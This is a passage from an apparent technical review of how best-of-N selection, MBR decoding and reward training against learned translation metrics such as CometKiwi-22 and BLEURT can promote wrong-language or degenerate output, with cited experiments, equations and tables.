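This example therefore shows a different kind of failure from the German and Spanish test by Knowles and colleagues. In that test, CometKiwi-22 often scored Spanish text above a correct German translation, whereas none of the candidates printed here is a correct Icelandic translation. A program that rejected the Chinese text would have had to choose another candidate, and the best of the printed ones is nonsense. (The other thousand or so candidates are unpublished and could include a passable Icelandic translation with a score of, say, 0.6.) The translation model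 contributed at least as much to this result as the metric did.

An Icelandic reader who knows no Chinese can understand neither the Chinese text nor the nonsense. The nonsense is worse in one respect, because a developer who reads neither Icelandic nor Chinese could easily publish it. The developer would notice Chinese characters at once, but the nonsense has Icelandic letters and Icelandic-looking endings in the right places.

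The example also lacks a simple control. The researchers printed the human Icelandic translation of the passage but not its CometKiwi-22 score, and the right remedy depends on that score. If it was 0.85, the metric would have ranked good Icelandic above the Chinese translation, and better candidates would have solved the problem. If it was 0.75, even the human translation would have lost to the Chinese one.

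### How far the evidence goes

Nobody rated the Icelandic outputs, so the only evidence that selection made them worse is the string-matching scores and the researchers' reading of the outputs. The scores are weaker evidence than they look, because they can fall while quality rises, as the slight dips in well-resourced pairs show. The fall in Icelandic was much larger, but chrF++ also gives some credit to nonsense that has the right letters. The winner at N = 1 shares words such as "ekki" ("not"), "sem" ("which") and "og" ("and") with the reference, while the winner at N = 1,024 shares almost nothing. Replacing the first with the second lowers chrF++, even though the first was no more useful to a reader.

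chrF's unusually close match with the Icelandic ratings at WMT25 is some reason to take a large fall seriously. But those ratings were of complete translation systems, most of them presumably far better at Icelandic than a 3B model, and few raters can have had to decide between gibberish and Chinese.

The large fall in BLEU and chrF++ therefore mainly indicates that the text moved away from Icelandic. The researchers identified unwanted code-switching as the cause by inspecting outputs, but described its frequency only as "often". They reported no rate, although language identification software could have measured one, at least for outputs wholly in Chinese.

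The share of outputs that switched language could be roughly estimated from chrF++ under generous assumptions. Suppose the average score fell from 24 at N = 1 to 18 at N = 1,024, every switched output was entirely in Chinese and scored about zero, and the other outputs kept their old average. Then about a quarter of the outputs would have switched. But some outputs are only partly Chinese, and selection also changes the scores of the rest, so the estimate could be much too high or too low.

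The researchers describe the printed example as a random test sentence, which hints at how often the output switched languages completely. If fewer than one sentence in twenty had ended up in Chinese, a single random pick would have had less than a 5% chance of finding one. Complete switches were therefore probably not very rare at N = 1,024, provided that the sentence was really drawn at random and not picked because someone happened to notice it. A more precise estimate would need more than one sentence.

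The results also depend on the choice of model. Alibaba trains its Qwen models on a great deal of Chinese text, so it isn't surprising that one would produce Chinese words when it lacks Icelandic ones. *SASFT* also found unwanted Chinese in responses from Google's and Meta's models, so the problem isn't unique to Qwen. But a model trained mostly on English and European text might switch to English or Danish instead, and CometKiwi-22 might reward that just as much. Icelandic readers would mind it less, and chrF++ would probably fall less, because those languages share most of their letters with Icelandic.

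Icelandic was also the only low-resource language tested, and it is not particularly hard for this family of metrics. Falcão and colleagues found that COMET-22 agreed with human scores far better for Icelandic than for Hausa. The problem could be worse in languages that the metrics handle less well, but the experiment did not test this.

The researchers have not filled these gaps in print. In September 2026, lead researcher Shaomu Tan's page in the ACL Anthology, which collects the field's main conference papers, listed no published version of the experiment, and so no added human ratings for Icelandic. All four researchers did later help build a new metric. *Remedy-R* (Tan, Mitani and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of that metric on wrong-language and mixed-language text, among other things.

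### Later experiments with the same method

*When is more search useful?* (Garcia Gilabert, Sennrich and Martins, 2026) is the closest repeat of this experiment, and it confirms the result for well-resourced languages but did not test Icelandic. The study also generated 1,024 candidates per source and selected among them with CometKiwi-22. It used three newer Qwen3 models and TowerPlus-2B, a model specialised for translation, to translate 960 English texts into Spanish, Russian and German.

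They wanted to know which texts benefit from more candidates. For each text i, they let Q_i(n) be the average COMET-22 score of the selected translation when the program chooses from n candidates, estimated by drawing 20 random subsets of that size. The total gain is then

$$G_i = Q_i(1024) - Q_i(1)$$

For TowerPlus-2B, about 60% of the texts had reached at least 95% of their total gain by 128 candidates, while the others kept improving. A fixed N of 1,024 therefore uses most of the computation on texts with little left to gain. In the other languages this only wastes computation, but in Icelandic the extra candidates gave rare outputs with inflated scores more chances to appear.

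The gains also tended to be larger where the translation model was less certain. Garcia Gilabert and colleagues measured uncertainty by how evenly the model spread its probability over the 32 most likely next tokens. Under selection by CometKiwi-22, the correlation between this measure and the total gain was between 0.35 and 0.43, depending on the model. This is encouraging for Spanish, because an uncertain model can still produce a good translation among its thousand attempts. The pattern is more worrying in a low-resource language, where uncertainty may also make the model slip into other languages, so the texts with the largest metric gains could be the ones that most need checking. This is a guess, because Garcia Gilabert and colleagues tested no low-resource language.

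Their scores don't suggest widespread switching to Chinese in Spanish, Russian or German. Such switching should have lowered the average COMET-22 scores, but these rose overall. This may be partly because they excluded every token with a probability below 0.5%, which removes the least likely switches. The filter probably would not have solved the problem in the Icelandic experiment, because in the *Language Confusion Gate* data, the wrong-language token was the most likely one more than half the time when Qwen3-8B was at risk of switching.

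Another experiment adds human comparisons and a model from outside the Qwen family. In *Ladders in Chaos*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) used two Qwen3 models and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to translate from English into Chinese, German, Russian, Dutch, Romanian and Arabic. They generated at most 30 candidates per text and used CometKiwi-XL to select among them. They generated the candidates either independently, as in the Icelandic experiment, or in sequence, by repeatedly asking the model for a better translation.

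Metric scores improved with selection in both cases. Human annotators who compared outputs from the larger Qwen3 model in five of the languages preferred the best of 30 sequential attempts to the first attempt for accuracy, fluency and style. The best sequential candidates also read better than the best independent ones, but were less accurate. Wu and colleagues deliberately chose languages in which the metrics are reliable, which was reasonable for their purpose but excludes the conditions under which selection failed in Icelandic.

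Tan also used the method in a WMT25 entry with Monz, described in *Simple Test Time Scaling for Machine Translation* (Tan and Monz, 2025). Their system translated Japanese to Chinese and generated 512 candidates with the 72B Qwen2.5 model. They chose 512 because earlier results suggested that doubling it would add very little. They ranked the candidates with two other quality estimators, MetricX and ReMedy, as well as CometKiwi-22, and took the candidate with the best average rank.

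The system came 4th of 41 in the automatic ranking, but human raters placed it between 8th and 13th, counting the human reference as an entrant. Tan and Monz suspect metric interference, because the automatic ranking used metrics closely related to two of their three estimators. The competition could hardly have exposed the Icelandic problem, in which the model drifts into Chinese, because Chinese was the target language.

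None of these later experiments covers a low-resource language, so the Icelandic result has no direct replication. The nearest support from a different model, estimator and set of languages comes from reinforcement learning. In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on a quality estimator's scores alone, and wrong-language output rose from 7.67% to 92.43%.

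## Why choosing among more candidates finds the metric's errors

A candidate can get the highest score because it is good or because the metric overrates it. The score can therefore be written as

$$s = q + e$$

where q is the translation's true quality for the person who requested it and e is the metric's error. Best-of-N selection uses only s, so it favours high q and high e together. Even if the errors average zero over all candidates, the winner's error is usually positive. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the term "winner's curse" for this, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize.

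Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, calculate the expected quality at a given score when q and e are independent and normally distributed:

$$E[q \mid s] = E[q] + (s - E[s])\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{\mathrm{Var}(q)+\mathrm{Var}(e)}$$

If quality has a standard deviation of 0.10 and the error 0.05, the fraction is 0.8, so a candidate that scores 0.20 above average is expected to be 0.16 better. If the two standard deviations are swapped, it is expected to be only 0.04 better. A low-resource language is more like the swapped case, because most candidates are similarly bad and the metric was trained on few ratings.

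But in this model a higher score always means higher expected quality, so extra candidates might waste computation but would not make the result worse on average. The model doesn't explain the switch to Chinese in the Icelandic experiment, because the error there isn't random noise. A Chinese translation is worth almost nothing to someone who asked for Icelandic, so nearly its whole score is error.

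### A rare candidate that always wins

Suppose a share p of a model's candidates are in the wrong language, and each of them scores above every candidate in the target language. One such candidate in the sample is then enough to win. The chance that N independent candidates include none is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that the wrong language wins is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^N$$

These values of p are illustrative, not measurements:

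| Share in the wrong language (p) | N = 16 | N = 64 | N = 256 | N = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 0.3% | 1% | 5% | 19% |
| 0.2% | 3% | 12% | 40% | 87% |
| 2% | 28% | 73% | 99% | over 99.9% |

At p = 0.2%, someone reading one translation per sentence would find one failure in 500 and might reasonably ignore it. With 1,024 candidates per sentence, the same model and metric would return the wrong language for most sentences.

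More generally, *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a metric has a defect only in the top-scoring share δ of candidates, the defect can change the average quality of the winner among N candidates by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^N times the full quality range. The defect therefore has little effect on average quality until N is about 1/δ, which is 500 candidates when δ is 0.2%. A successful trial with 64 candidates is thus weak evidence that the metric will work with 1,024.

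At N = 1,024, half of the selected translations come from the top 0.07% of the model's candidates by metric score. A metric's average agreement with human ratings hardly depends on how it scores that group.

### When good candidates can compete

The formula assumes that no candidate in the target language can match the wrong-language ones. Now let a share g of the candidates be good translations in the target language that score just as high, so that each high-scoring candidate is equally likely to win. The chance that the wrong language wins becomes

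$$P = \frac{p}{p+g}\left[1-(1-p-g)^N\right]$$

With p still at 0.2%, this gives:

| Good, high-scoring candidates (g) | N = 16 | N = 64 | N = 256 | N = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 12% | 40% | 87% |
| 0.2% | 3% | 11% | 32% | 49% |
| 2% | 3% | 7% | 9% | 9% |
| 20% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The risk now levels off at p/(p + g). If one candidate in five is good, the risk stays near 1% however many candidates the program generates. If the good candidates score higher than the wrong-language ones, the risk eventually falls towards zero.

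*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) analyses a similar case, in which the scorer only accepts or rejects each output. It concludes that drawing more samples fully compensates for wrongly rejecting good outputs, but not for wrongly accepting bad ones. The first claim is true only if the scorer accepts no bad outputs. If it accepts some, rejecting good translations lowers g, which raises the level at which the risk settles.

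The effect therefore depends on both model size and language resources. A larger model or more training text in the target language should raise g and probably lower p. Even a small model produces enough good candidates in Spanish or German to compete with the wrong-language ones. In Icelandic, a small model may produce none, so a Chinese candidate scores highest. That would explain why the largest model was the exception in the Icelandic experiment.

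A larger model doesn't always help in this way. Gao and colleagues compared language models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters on general instructions in English. The larger model gained less from selection, but its quality peaked after almost the same amount of selection. Both models could presumably write acceptable English answers, whereas in Icelandic, model size may determine whether any candidate is acceptable.

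If the metric scored Chinese output above even excellent Icelandic translations, g would stay at zero, and a better translation model would help only by lowering p.

### How far selection moves the output

Researchers often measure the strength of selection by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the selected outputs and the model's ordinary outputs. For each selected output, one takes the logarithm of its probability under selection divided by its probability under the model alone, then averages over the selected outputs. The result is zero if selection changes nothing. For best-of-N selection,

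$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \le \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

With natural logarithms, the right-hand side is 1.84 for N = 16 and 5.93 for N = 1,024. The unit is the nat.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula is only an upper bound, although many papers treat it as an equality. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Selection can at most make the better output certain, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as the number of candidates increases.

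The formula is accurate when identical outputs are rare. Beirami and colleagues state this condition as N² times the probability of the most likely output being far below 1. For 1,024 candidates, every possible translation would need a probability well under one in a million. A long passage of invented Icelandic probably meets this condition, but a short sentence like "The ferry leaves at noon" probably doesn't, because a good model would translate it the same way many times.

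The divergence measures how much selection changes the output, but not whether the output improves. In the illustrative case with p = 0.2% and no good candidates, raising the share of wrong-language results from 0.2% to 87% accounts for at least 5.0 of the 5.9 nats available. In Spanish, the same divergence could come almost entirely from selecting better translations.

### Light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors

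The effect of choosing from very many candidates depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. If the errors are light-tailed, as in a normal distribution, large ones are so rare that an extremely high score is likely to reflect some real quality. If the errors are heavy-tailed, an extremely high score is most likely due to a single very large error, so it is almost no evidence of quality.

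*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves two results for metric errors that are independent of quality. If the errors have sufficiently light tails and quality has no upper limit, expected quality keeps growing as the required score rises. If the errors are heavy-tailed and quality is not heavy-tailed, expected quality returns to the average of unselected outputs as the required score rises.

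Translation quality has an upper limit, a case that Gui and colleagues cover. If the metric's errors are normally distributed, quality approaches the best possible as the number of candidates grows. If the errors follow a Laplace distribution, whose tails shrink exponentially, quality levels off above the average. Heavy-tailed errors again bring quality back to the average, but the decline may start only after many candidates. In simulations with up to 512 candidates, quality fell with the heaviest-tailed errors but not with mildly heavy-tailed ones, although in theory it must eventually fall there too.

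If errors are independent of quality, the worst outcome in the long run is that selection does no better than choosing at random. Selection can do worse than that when the errors depend on quality. Gui and colleagues show that this can happen even with normally distributed errors, if their spread is largest among the worst candidates. In one simulated case where selection failed, the scorer's rank accuracy was still 0.828.

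Wrong-language output is a clear example of such dependence, because the metric's error is largest for candidates that are nearly useless to the reader. Such output can be selected even without heavy tails, if CometKiwi-22 gives a Chinese translation an ordinary good score and all the Icelandic candidates score badly.

Dependence between error and quality may also be common elsewhere. Kwa and colleagues found that the scores of two reward models, networks trained to predict human preferences, looked mostly light-tailed. They therefore suspect that this dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw quality decline under strong selection.

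### When more candidates start to hurt

To observe that decline without paying for huge numbers of human ratings, Gao and colleagues let a large reward model stand in for people. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements, used these to select outputs, and checked the winners with the large one. True reward rose and then fell, following

$$R(d) = d(\alpha-\beta d), \qquad d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

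where α and β depend on the scorer. They chose this curve from results with up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted results with up to 60,000. If the peak were at N = 16, about 36% of the peak gain would remain at N = 1,024, and all of it would be gone by about N = 4,200.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat selection as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring incorrect one. Suppose both groups' scores are normally distributed, with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w. If correct answers have the higher mean but incorrect ones have the wider spread, selection helps at first and then hurts. The turning point is roughly

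$$N^* = \exp\!\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

If correct answers have a mean score of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and wrong answers have a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.10, N* is about 3,000. If the mean for correct answers drops to 0.60, N* is about 7. So a modest loss in the metric's ability to separate good answers from bad can make a previously safe number of candidates harmful.

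Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, avoid assuming a particular error distribution. They prove that, once N is large enough, the shortfall from a good standard of output is at most about

$$\frac{C\log(1/\varepsilon)}{N}+\sqrt{N}\,\varepsilon$$

on a quality scale from 0 to 1, leaving out constant factors. Here ε is the scorer's root-mean-square error over the model's own outputs, and C is larger when the model rarely produces good outputs. The first term falls as N grows because good candidates become more likely to appear. The second rises because candidates with large errors do too.

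A metric that overrates 0.2% of candidates by 0.8 and scores the rest exactly right has an ε of only 0.036, which would look excellent in an ordinary evaluation. But the second term of the bound is 0.14 at N = 16 and 1.1 at N = 1,024. The latter exceeds the entire quality scale, so the guarantee is useless at that N. The bound describes the worst case and may be too pessimistic for a particular metric, though Huang and colleagues prove that losses can grow at this rate.

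Both terms are likely to be worse for low-resource languages. A weak translation model has a large C, so it needs many candidates to produce a good one. But a metric with few relevant ratings probably has a large ε, which makes it risky to choose among many candidates.

The number of ratings also limits how much selection is useful. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable gain grows roughly as

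$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}\}}$$

where M is the number of preference comparisons used to train the scorer. Since the divergence for best-of-N is close to log N − 1, this suggests that the useful N grows at most in proportion to M. A language with a hundredth of the ratings might then support about a hundredth as many candidates. This is only a rough guide for CometKiwi-22, which can apply what it learned from ratings in other languages to Icelandic.

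### What researchers still have to measure

Neither the theory nor the scores alone give p, g or the distribution of errors for a particular language and translation model. Yano and colleagues propose a stopping rule that sorts the scores into two groups and treats the higher-scoring group as correct. In the Icelandic example, that group would be the Chinese text.

Tests with known correct answers are more informative. Gui and colleagues found that the highest-scoring outputs were worse than average in only six of 65 combinations of task and reward model, all in one programming task. Choosing outputs by an imperfect score often works, so a failure in one language doesn't imply failure in the others.

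The Icelandic experiment allows a rough estimate of p for one sentence. In *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*, Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025) generated 1,024 candidates once and sampled the smaller sets from them. If 11 of the 1,024 had been high-scoring Chinese translations, a random set of 256 would have missed them all only about 4% of the time. The actual set of 256 contained none, so the full 1,024 probably contained between one and ten, which puts p between 0.1% and 1%.

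Measuring p precisely would take many more candidates. To keep the risk below 5% at N = 1,024 when no good candidate can outscore a wrong-language one, p must be below about 0.005%. Showing this with 95% confidence would require sampling about 60,000 candidates for one source text and finding none in the wrong language.

Estimating p from candidates pooled across many texts takes less computation, but the average can be misleading when p varies between sentences. If p is 0.2% for every sentence, 87% of the results at N = 1,024 are in the wrong language. If p is 0.4% for half the sentences and zero for the rest, the average is still 0.2%, but only 49% of the results are in the wrong language.

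The value of p also depends on how the program generates candidates. At each step, Tan and colleagues sampled only from the most likely tokens that together made up 95% of the probability, which should have removed some of the rarest switches. A language filter would lower p further by discarding wrong-language candidates before the metric scores them.

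## Other experiments in optimising translations against a metric

Best-of-N selection scores each candidate on its own, so one overrated translation is enough to win. MBR decoding compares the candidates with one another. From a set of candidates C for a source x, the program keeps

$$y^* = \underset{h \in C}{\arg\max}\; \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{h' \in C} u(x, h, h')$$

where u is the metric's score for candidate h when another candidate, h′, takes the place of the reference. With COMET-22 as the metric, the other candidates supply something that CometKiwi-22 never gets, namely text that is usually in the target language.

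### When the other candidates protect the target language

How much this helps depends on how many candidates are in the wrong language and how well the rest agree. Suppose a share w of the candidates are in the wrong language. Let a be the average score of one target-language candidate against another, b the same for two wrong-language candidates, and c the score across the two groups. If a and b are both larger than c, the wrong-language group has the higher average when

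$$w > \frac{a-c}{(a-c)+(b-c)}$$

Zouhar and colleagues' averages for COMET-22 suggest rough values. Correct translations scored about 0.85, and Chinese text scored 0.54 where the user had asked for Russian. With b at 0.85 and c at 0.54, the threshold is:

| Agreement among target-language candidates (a) | Share at which the wrong language wins |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | 50% |
| 0.70 | 34% |
| 0.60 | 16% |
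| 0.54 or lower | Any share |

A lone Chinese candidate loses if the others are good Icelandic translations, because they resemble one another more than they resemble it. This protection disappears if half the candidates are Chinese, or if the Icelandic candidates are all different nonsense and so don't resemble one another. A weak model could therefore return Chinese under MBR decoding too, although this conclusion comes from a calculation and was not tested in the Icelandic experiment.

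Extra candidates mostly make the averages more precise. They don't raise the risk as they do in best-of-N selection. A share of 0.2% stays far below a threshold of 16%, whether the program generates 100 candidates or 1,000.

With chrF as the metric, c is close to zero when Chinese is compared with Icelandic. A lone Chinese candidate therefore ranks below even nonsensical candidates, as long as those share some character sequences with each other.

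### Wrong numbers, wrong names and copied sources

Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, used MBR decoding to look for faults in COMET. They generated 100 candidate translations for each of about 1,000 sentences in each direction between German and English. They compared the translations selected with two COMET models, from 2020 and 2021, to those selected with BLEU and chrF++.

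In one example, a musician leaves a band in 1970, but the translation chosen with COMET gives the year as 1980. Most of the candidates in such cases had the right number, but COMET penalised wrong numbers too little. After checking the errors by hand, the researchers found that 4.4% of numbers were wrong in translations chosen with BLEU and 4.6% with chrF++. The figure was 7.2% with the 2020 COMET model, trained on direct assessments, and 16.6% with the 2021 model, trained to predict MQM scores.

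They then altered one detail at a time in the human translation and measured how far its average score against the 100 candidates fell. On the 2020 model's scale, which is wider than COMET-22's, changing a number lowered the score by 0.037 on average and changing a name lowered it by 0.068. Changing an ordinary noun lowered it by 0.232, although a wrong year can mislead a reader more than a wrong noun.

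The same test included an untranslated copy of the source, the only wrong-language text among candidates in the target language. Replacing an English translation with a German copy lowered the COMET score by 0.593, and replacing a German translation with an English copy lowered it by 1.449. These are heavy penalties, as the calculation above predicts for candidates that agree well. Unrelated sentences in the right language lowered the score even more, by 1.277 and 1.560 respectively, so COMET gave the German copy considerable credit for its meaning. Both languages have plenty of data, so the test doesn't show what happens when the other candidates are poor.

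Amrhein and Sennrich also tried to correct the fault through training. To some 640,000 ordinary examples, they added about 61,000 with altered numbers or names and lower ratings. This reduced the fault but did not fully remove it. They suspect that the encoder gives different numbers very similar vectors from the start. If so, a metric's tolerance of the wrong language, which also comes from the encoder, may be equally hard to correct through training.

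### Metric gains that people did not confirm

Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) checked such choices against human ratings in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*. Some of the languages they tested have far fewer resources than German. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro generated 128 candidate translations per source. Raters marked errors in translations of 400 segments for each of six language pairs, and the same rater handled all translations of a given segment. The scores below are MQM error scores from 0 to 25, where lower is better. The ordinary translation is the one the model produces by taking the most likely token at every step.

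| Language pair | Ordinary translation | MBR with MetricX | Best of 128 by MetricX-QE |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 2.22 | 2.38 | 2.32 |
| Chinese to English | 2.56 | 3.15 | 3.05 |
| English to Hindi | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1.09 |
| English to Swahili | 1.03 | 1.08 | 0.95 |
| English to Hausa | 1.02 | 1.07 | 1.04 |
| English to Malayalam | 1.74 | 1.70 | 2.60 |
| All segments | 1.52 | 1.59 | 1.77 |

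Raters found that selecting translations with MetricX-QE, the version that uses no reference, made them worse overall, but scores from other learned metrics improved. Across all 14 language pairs in the study, the average XCOMET-XXL score rose from 82.3 to 84.4 and the CometKiwi-XXL score from 76.8 to 78.3. The string-matching metric, chrF, fell from 57.2 to 49.3, this time matching the raters' judgement.

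The largest loss was in Malayalam, where the error score rose by about half. Metrics built for Indian or African languages did no better. MBR decoding with IndicCOMET gave an error score of 2.29 in Malayalam, and selection by AfriCOMET-QE gave 1.44 in Swahili, both significantly worse than the ordinary translation. Choosing by several metrics at once did improve on the ordinary translation.

Most of the damage in Malayalam was to accuracy, where the error score under MetricX-QE rose from 0.94 to 1.56. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that selection used to help mainly by improving fluency, and that language models now write fluently without it. They also point out that MetricX, used for MBR decoding, ignores the source, so a fluent mistake scores higher when many candidates share it. In one Chinese example, the seller says an item hasn't shipped yet, but the selected translation says it is out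 of stock. Output in the wrong language would also score higher if many candidates were in that language.

These results seem to contradict the Japanese ratings from the tests that accompanied the Icelandic experiment, where selecting translations with CometKiwi-22 clearly helped. But the experiments used different baselines, translation models, metrics and languages. Tan and colleagues compared the selected translation with a single random sample, which is usually worse than the model's most likely output, so part of their gain may have come from avoiding bad samples.

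The error scores for Malayalam, Swahili and Hausa cover lower-resource languages, but they can't show how much of the error was unwanted code-switching, because the published categories (accuracy, fluency and other) don't count it separately.

### Why a second metric is a weak check

In 2025, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, gave metric interference a formal definition. A metric M normally judges an output h(x) that owes nothing to it. Under interference the score becomes

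$$\hat{q} = M(x,\; h(x; M'),\; r)$$

where r is the reference and M′ is the metric that helped to produce the output. M′ may be M itself or another metric that tends to make the same mistakes.

They measured the effect with a 7-billion-parameter translation model, TOWER-V2, which generated 20 candidates per source. These are some of the scores for English to Chinese:

| Method | chrF | COMET-22 | BLEURT | CometKiwi-22 |
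|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary translation | 43.23 | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 |
| MBR with chrF | 43.45 | 87.15 | 72.78 | 81.16 |
| MBR with COMET-22 | 39.75 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 38.91 | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 |

BLEURT is a learned metric from Google that compares a translation with a reference and doesn't use the source. Each metric gave its highest score to the translations it had helped to choose. COMET-22 and BLEURT scores conflicted here on each other's choices, but comparing the two may not be a reliable check. In the other three language directions (German to English, English to German and Chinese to English), MBR decoding with either metric raised the scores from all the learned metrics.

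To separate interference from real improvement, Pombal and colleagues also compared the 7B model with its 70B relative, without optimising either model's translations against a metric. COMET-22 and chrF agreed on the direction of change for more than 70% of translations. When the change came from MBR decoding with COMET-22, agreement fell to about 63%. Even where chrF hadn't changed, COMET-22 rose by almost two points on average. With an ordinary gain of that size, we would expect people to favour the system about 95% of the time.

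MBR decoding with BLEURT distorted COMET-22's scores in the same direction, only less. The reason is simple if each metric's score is the true quality plus an error. Let the errors be e₁ for the metric that chooses and e₂ for the metric that checks. If both are normally distributed around zero with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation ρ, then

$$E[e_2 \mid e_1] = \rho\,\frac{\sigma_2}{\sigma_1}\,e_1$$

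Choosing translations by one metric can also inflate the score of a second metric used to check them. If the choice inflates the first metric's score by four points, and the two metrics' errors have equal spread and a correlation of 0.5, the second score is inflated by two points. The second score avoids this inflation only if the errors are uncorrelated. Learned metrics often use the same encoder and are trained on the same WMT ratings, so their errors are probably well correlated.

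Pombal and colleagues found the same distortion when they compared COMET-22 with human scores for English to Chinese. It also affected language models used as judges. When Prometheus 2 selected the translations, the average score it gave rose from 3.54 to 4.06, but both COMET-22 and chrF scores fell.

Using a metric to filter training data did much less harm. The team fine-tuned a small Gemma model on 80,000 examples chosen from 10 million. For English to Chinese, filtering with CometKiwi-22 raised every score, including chrF from 24.36 to 26.57. Filtering only selects among human-made examples, so it is less likely to promote strange output. All these experiments used German, Chinese and English, so they establish the general mechanism but don't directly test it in low-resource languages.

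### One hotel review for every reference

Training against a metric goes further than selection, because it changes the model that generates the candidates. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, fine-tuned small translation models by minimum risk training, which lowers the quantity

$$R(\theta) = \sum_{(x,y)}\sum_{\hat{y}} P(\hat{y}\mid x;\theta)\,\Delta(\hat{y},y)$$

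Here y is the reference, ŷ a possible output, θ the model's weights, and Δ a penalty that shrinks as the metric's score rises. In practice the inner sum covered 12 candidates per source. Training lowers R by moving probability towards outputs that score well.

The English-to-German model collapsed when it was optimised against BLEURT. For 689 of 3,003 test sentences, it produced the same clumsy German hotel review, which praises the location and the staff and contains a garbled word for "helpful". Another 386 sentences got a version that differed by one capital letter. BLEURT scored this text 0.87 against the reference "123" and 0.83 against an English sentence about sunshine. Because BLEURT doesn't use the source, the text works as a universal translation for any source sentence.

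During training, the BLEURT score rose by 15% while BLEU fell to zero. A model trained to maximise BARTScore, which uses a language model's probabilities, ended up repeating "Mallorca!" over and over.

Yan and colleagues trace the hotel review to the translation model's training data, which contained many such reviews, so the model could produce one easily. BLEURT, which was trained on related data, failed to penalise it. Optimising for the 2020 version of COMET caused no such collapse in English to German, though BLEU fell by 15%, perhaps because the translations became freer. Yan and colleagues also found that metrics built on the same pretrained network tended to rise and fall together, which fits the account of metric interference.

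The hotel review is more or less in the right language but has the wrong meaning, which is almost the opposite error to a faithful translation into Chinese. It shows that training against a metric can produce an output that the metric overrates and that nobody had thought to test for. English to German is also a well-resourced pair, so abundant ratings don't prevent this.

### Wrong-language output as a training target

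In *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) used quality estimators as the reward and saw wrong-language output spread. In each round, their model generated eight candidates for each of 1,024 sources, and they then trained it on the candidate the estimator scored highest for each source.

One Chinese source text was a heading about how to drink a brand of whisky. The estimator, an older model related to CometKiwi-22, gave the correct English translation 2.84 and a German translation 4.58. It gave 5.60 to an English version that added invented advice on responsible drinking.

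A few such errors can multiply quickly. Suppose a wrong-language candidate always wins and the model learns to reproduce the winners exactly. If the share of wrong-language output starts at p₀, then after t rounds it is

$$p_t = 1-(1-p_0)^{8^t}$$

Starting from 0.2%, the share would be 1.6% after one round, 12% after two, 64% after three and over 99.9% after four. Four rounds with eight candidates each amount to a single choice among 4,096. This is an upper limit, because real models learn more slowly and some correct candidates win. But He and colleagues observed the same pattern, with error rates staying low for much of the training and then surging.

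The worst result came from NLLB-200, the system for 200 languages, in a low-resource setting with Ukrainian, Czech and English. "Low-resource" here refers to the 200,000 sentence pairs used for the initial fine-tuning. Ukrainian and Czech themselves have plenty of text. The evaluation used COMET-22 and BLEURT, neither of which had served as the reward:

| Direction | COMET-22 before | COMET-22 after | BLEURT before | BLEURT after |
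|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Ukrainian | 83.1 | 85.2 | 70.2 | 72.5 |
| Ukrainian to English | 71.1 | 64.7 | 62.7 | 33.2 |
| Ukrainian to Czech | 73.2 | 70.5 | 61.5 | 29.7 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 57.3 | 73.8 | 43.4 | 30.1 |
| Average | 71.2 | 73.6 | 59.4 | 41.4 |

He et al. inspected the outputs and found severe wrong-language errors. COMET-22 scores fell in two translation directions, but far less than BLEURT scores did, and rose by 16.5 points for Czech to Ukrainian. The average COMET-22 score also rose. A developer who trusted COMET-22 because it uses a reference and wasn't the reward would have kept the damaged model.

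When He and colleagues excluded candidates that were in the wrong language or had an implausible length, BLEURT rose to 65.9 instead of falling, which makes it fairly clear that those errors caused the collapse. Llama 2 improved on both metrics when trained with the same estimator in the same languages without this exclusion, so the estimator's flaw was not enough to cause the collapse by itself. NLLB-200 may have been more vulnerable because it can write in so many languages.

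This result is direct evidence that using a metric as a reward can promote wrong-language output. *Mending the Holes*, in which such output rose above 90%, supports the same conclusion. Neither experiment measured phrases in another language within an otherwise correct sentence.

### Rewarding a model with CometKiwi-XL

Feng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *MT-R1-Zero*, applied a newer form of reinforcement learning to Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. For each source the model writes eight outputs, each with some reasoning followed by a translation. Training then favours outputs according to how far their reward r lies above the group's average:

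$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}$$

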